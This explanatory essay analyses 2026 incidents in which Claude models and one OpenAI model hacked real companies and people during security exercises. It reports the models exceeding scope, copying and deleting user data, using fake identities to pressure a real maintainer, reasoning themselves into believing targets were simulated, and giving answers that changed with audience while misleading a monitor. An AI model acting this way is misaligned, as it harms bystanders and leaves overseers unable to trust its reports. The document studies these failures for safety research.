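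Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the experiment later that year on a Llama model with only 8 billion weights, and it too succeeded about 20% of the time. The model did much worse when it had to pick the concept from a list, or when the researchers reworded the question about whether anything had been injected. But it could classify the strength of the injection into one of four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A model may therefore detect an unusual change in its activations without being able to identify it.

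A model can report that it is being tested without introspecting. If it reads a prompt and answers "this is a test", it is classifying the prompt, and researchers can check the answer against where the prompt came from. A correct answer is evidence of context recognition even if the model has no access to its own activations. But if a model writes "I refused because I thought this was a test", it is making a claim about what caused its behaviour, which the origin of the prompt can't confirm. To test that claim, researchers would have to change only the evidence that the task was a test and see whether the model still refused.

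## What did models believe when an exercise reached real systems?

Anthropic had an unplanned chance to run that kind of experiment in the summer of 2026. Several of its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises, while writing in their reasoning that these systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic could rerun the models from chosen points with different evidence and see whether they still went ahead.

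The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a hidden piece of text on a target system. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because an outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises with a misconfiguration. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the released versions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents, which Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 runs. It began looking after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A fourth incident came to light in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

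| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered one company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Entered an outside organisation's systems after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
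| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and copied and deleted user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar case. Irregular found that OpenAI's models had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company.

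### Two accounts, six weeks apart

On July 30, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. Its models had read that they had no internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. The company considered this closer to a fault in how the exercises were set up than to a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

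Even in this account, Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself out of the worry, and Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on. By August 31, Anthropic had named two alignment problems, recklessness and motivated reasoning, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By motivated reasoning, it meant that the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing in the simulation. It left open what the models had known and whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

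Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) withdrew the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since studied the first three incidents with four methods, two of which still depend on what a model writes about itself.

### What Mythos 5 wrote

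The simplest way to find out what a model believed is to read its chain of thought. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and Anthropic found only three cases, about 1% of all actions, in which its reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. In the other 27% it didn't address the question.

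Anthropic then showed each action's output, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it didn't during the incident.

The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the separate instances hadn't read the prompt that said there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change her mind, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. If the outputs are independent, seven of them multiply the odds for the real internet by 2⁷, or 128, making it more probable than a simulation. The outputs aren't independent,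 because a complete replica of the internet could explain them all at once. But then the conclusion should have depended on how likely it was that anyone had built such a replica, and Mythos 5 never tested the idea systematically.

A chain of thought is also an incomplete record, because models don't always write down what influences them, and it can mislead readers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as permitted. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. The July account had made much the same mistake.

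### What it answered when asked

The second method is to cut the transcript off, insert a question from a human and see what the model replies. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package.

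This looks like someone who knows at first that he may be doing harm and gradually talks himself out of it, though the end of the transcript fits that description less well. When a transcript grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. After the first compaction the rate of admissions fell to almost zero, and after the second it jumped to about 40% before settling near 30%. The model's answers therefore depended on which version of its history it was given, as well as on how far it had gone.

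The answers also depended on who would read them. When the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see, admissions rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people. But the wording might also have suggested to the model that it had something to confess. We can't tell from this result alone which answer was closer to the belief the model would otherwise have acted on.

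Some of the answers contradicted each other. Mythos 5 once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it replied that 5 had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less, though it had received no new evidence. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it responded to this kind of challenge by claiming that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

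Asking a model about its situation can change its answer, just as asking whether it is being tested can. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" often produced different answers. If a model forms an opinion only when asked, that opinion also can't explain what the model did before.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests a model's behavior without relying on its account of itself. Anthropic returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, edited the preceding output to make the environment look more real or more simulated, and let the model continue for five turns. Evidence that the environment was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic made the edits at an earlier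 point, while the model was only exploring, they again made no clear difference to its actions.

If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it believed the target was simulated, casting doubt on that belief should have made it go ahead less often. A defender of the July account could reply that "might be real" is a weak statement. A person might write it after raising her estimate that the target was real from 1% to 10%, and still think a simulation far more likely. But she would then be accepting a one-in-ten chance of attacking strangers, so her problem would no longer be mainly a mistake about her situation.

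Mythos 5 behaved differently after a stronger edit, in which Anthropic added a line to the output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was neither an emulation nor a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So it did distinguish real targets from simulated ones and act on the difference, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

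Reminders of the rules had a similar effect, which wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The environment was the same in the first row and the fourth, but by the fourth the model had added a few more turns of its own work, which more than halved the effect of an explicit instruction. Anthropic suspects that the same momentum from earlier work shaped how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence, and it saw the pattern in the other two incidents as well.

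The main weakness of resampling is that the model starts from a transcript in which it has already done questionable things, so some of its behaviour may just continue that pattern. When a rerun lasts several turns, another Claude model also has to invent the computer's replies, which may contain clues that the real replies lacked.

### Reading the activations

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs that Mythos 5's activations didn't match its words. A natural language autoencoder describes a set of activations in a paragraph of ordinary text. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

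With the T-lens, Anthropic found signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of the positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The sentences themselves contained no such words. The autoencoder's descriptions included something like "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model had referred to a simulation. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but the autoencoder's description was that a real one had just loaded.

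These results are weak evidence of unspoken doubt. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. The word "real" might also appear in a description because the difference between simulated and real is part of the topic when a model writes about a simulated internet. It would help to know how often the same phrase appears when a model correctly says it is in a simulation.

Anthropic also searched the model's answers to questions for signs that it was rationalising, and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 answers. One of the tool's descriptions read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be a fair summary of the text, since the model was arguing that it was in a simulation. If so, the description added nothing to what the researchers could already read in the text.

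Anthropic says that it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Experience is a reasonable ground for trusting a tool, but these are also the two methods that rely on the model to report its reasons accurately, and the July account went wrong by relying on such reports. The resampling results seem more informative for this question, because they show how the evidence changed the model's actions.

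### A model that checked, and one that knew

The research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, examined the question much more closely. When its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model went looking for it, reached the internet, and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica.

Some of the model's evidence did suggest a simulation, such as a missing public storage site that is well known and replies that came back implausibly fast. But a separate instance that saw the evidence piece by piece judged 66% of it to be a sign of the real internet, compared with 31% for the model itself. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. It was more willing than Mythos 5 to admit its bias. When a questioner accused it of bias, it conceded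 at least some in every answer, and in 28% of answers it went on to conclude that the environment was real.

Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. Reruns from the same point make this look more like luck, although Anthropic had treated it as grounds for optimism in July.

| What Anthropic changed | Reruns in which the model backed off within ten actions |
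|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning made to begin with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning made to begin by stating that the environment was simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | 100% |

A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions could still add up. If each stretch of ten actions were independent, the model would more likely than not stop within 130 actions (1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 0.52). But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

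The table shows a much closer link between what this model wrote and what it did than there was in Mythos 5. But a sentence placed at the start of a model's reasoning could work like an instruction rather than evidence, and the neutral statement also had some effect. A better sign that the model cared whether its targets were real came when Anthropic's instructions let it end a broken task without penalty. It then gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was down.

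Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When questioned during the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time, and that it was authorised to enter the company's systems 75% of the time. It thought the most likely explanation was that the organisers had arranged access with the company. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed how often the model acted against the target (69% before and 67% after). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm message from the user cut it to zero.

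This is what we would expect if Opus 4.7 had misjudged where the exercise ended. It recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise. However, its reasoning mentioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns, and when a questioner asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. Its "belief" that it had permission may have been little more than a failure to consider the question.

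The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the attacked systems as part of the exercise. It had also tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth.

### Why a simulation can't settle it

Because there were only seven runs, Anthropic built simulations of the incidents so that it could test several models repeatedly. In one simulation, the model could solve the exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are probably too high, because the program that ran the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

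In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people in it for bots or actors. The later models also did serious harm only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true in these experiments.

This makes the results hard to apply to the incidents. Two models could both write "this is a simulation" in 90% of simulated runs, but on the real internet the first might write it 5% of the time and the second 90%. Only the first can tell a simulation from the real thing, yet both would get the same score on a simulated test. To measure the difference, researchers would also need runs in which the model can harm real systems. Nobody should create those on purpose, which is partly why the accidental ones are valuable.

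Replaying the original transcripts avoids some of the problem, because the computer's replies in them came from the real internet. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and later models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, and sampled one turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of these replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript. The later models were also continuing another model's transcript, so we don't know whether they would have reached the same point on their own.

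A simulation can still show that a model's actions conflict with its statements. If a model writes that an attack would hurt a real person and then attacks, the two conflict whether or not the person exists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used its simulations this way after an incident of its own.

### The British incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models in July 2026. The models had internet access by design, so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. In August, AISI could not say when the model had thought it was in a test.

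iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of the model's reasoning in which it decides that "GitHub is genuinely real". (GitHub is the website that hosted the project.) It then seems to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the exercise anyway. So "does the model think this is real?" may have no single answer, because a model can accept that a website is real and still treat the people who use it as characters.

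*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's later experiments, which used simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic separately replayed the exercise from one point in the transcript and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

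The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The rate of attacks did not fall. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the upload. The difference may be that Anthropic's line appeared in the latest output, just before the model had to act, while AISI's was part of a summary of the past. Anthropic's reminders about scope also became much less effective within a few turns. But the two teams used different scenarios as well, so this explanation is only a guess.

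Nearly all the other figures in this section come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR will have access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, assesses part of Anthropic's broader August report on risks rather than the four incidents. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says there were no redactions. The review therefore can't serve as an independent check on what Anthropic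 concluded about the incidents.

### Four readings

The July account, that the models acted on a false belief, fits the research model best. That model investigated, reached a wrong conclusion, and behaved differently when its reasoning began with the correct conclusion. The account fits Mythos 5 poorly, because evidence that changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its target did not clearly change what it did.

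Mythos 5 behaved as if the question of whether its targets were real mattered only once somebody had answered it. Five times, it responded to a sign of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. These remarks could suggest that it didn't care whether the targets were real, but it made none of them while considering a harmful action. Complete indifference also can't explain why one unambiguous line stopped it from using the original route.

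Anthropic's preferred explanation, motivated reasoning, combines two claims. The first, which is well supported, is that the models were more inclined to think their targets were simulated than the evidence justified. The second is that they did so *because* it let them continue. The Indian Express reports that in AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 never gave a mistaken justification for thinking that its targets were real. A merely careless reasoner would probably make mistakes in both directions.

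However, a habit from training could produce the same one-sided pattern without any motive. Anthropic says many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was fake, which it was. Like AlphaZero, which only ever played games, a model that trains almost entirely in simulations has little reason to learn what a real system looks like.

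A simulated task could test whether a model calls systems simulated out of habit or because that answer lets it finish. The task would allow the model to finish only if the system in front of it was live. A model with the habit would still tend to say that the system was simulated, and give up, while a model that reasons towards whatever lets it finish would start finding signs that the system was real.

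The last possibility is that Mythos 5 had no settled belief. We usually credit people with a belief when it shows up consistently in what they say and do. Mythos 5's answers changed with the audience, the latest summary of its history and a single sceptical question, and its actions often followed none of them. A liar's answers also change with the audience, but a steady view guides his actions, and it is hard to say what that view would have been for Mythos 5. The evidence fits better with a strong tendency to continue the task and to describe the situation in whatever way suited continuing. Only a flat contradiction in the most recent text could reliably interrupt that tendency. This explanation is compatible with motivated reasoning, if "motivated" doesn't imply that the model secretly knew better. The readings of its activations are too weak to show that it did.

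Anthropic now recommends that people who run such exercises write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which makes this uncertainty matter less. A model that is told it has no internet access and then finds itself online has a reason to think the internet is fake. A rule against access applies whether or not the model thinks the internet is real. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when such a rule was the last thing it had read, but it would still have needed reminding a few turns later.
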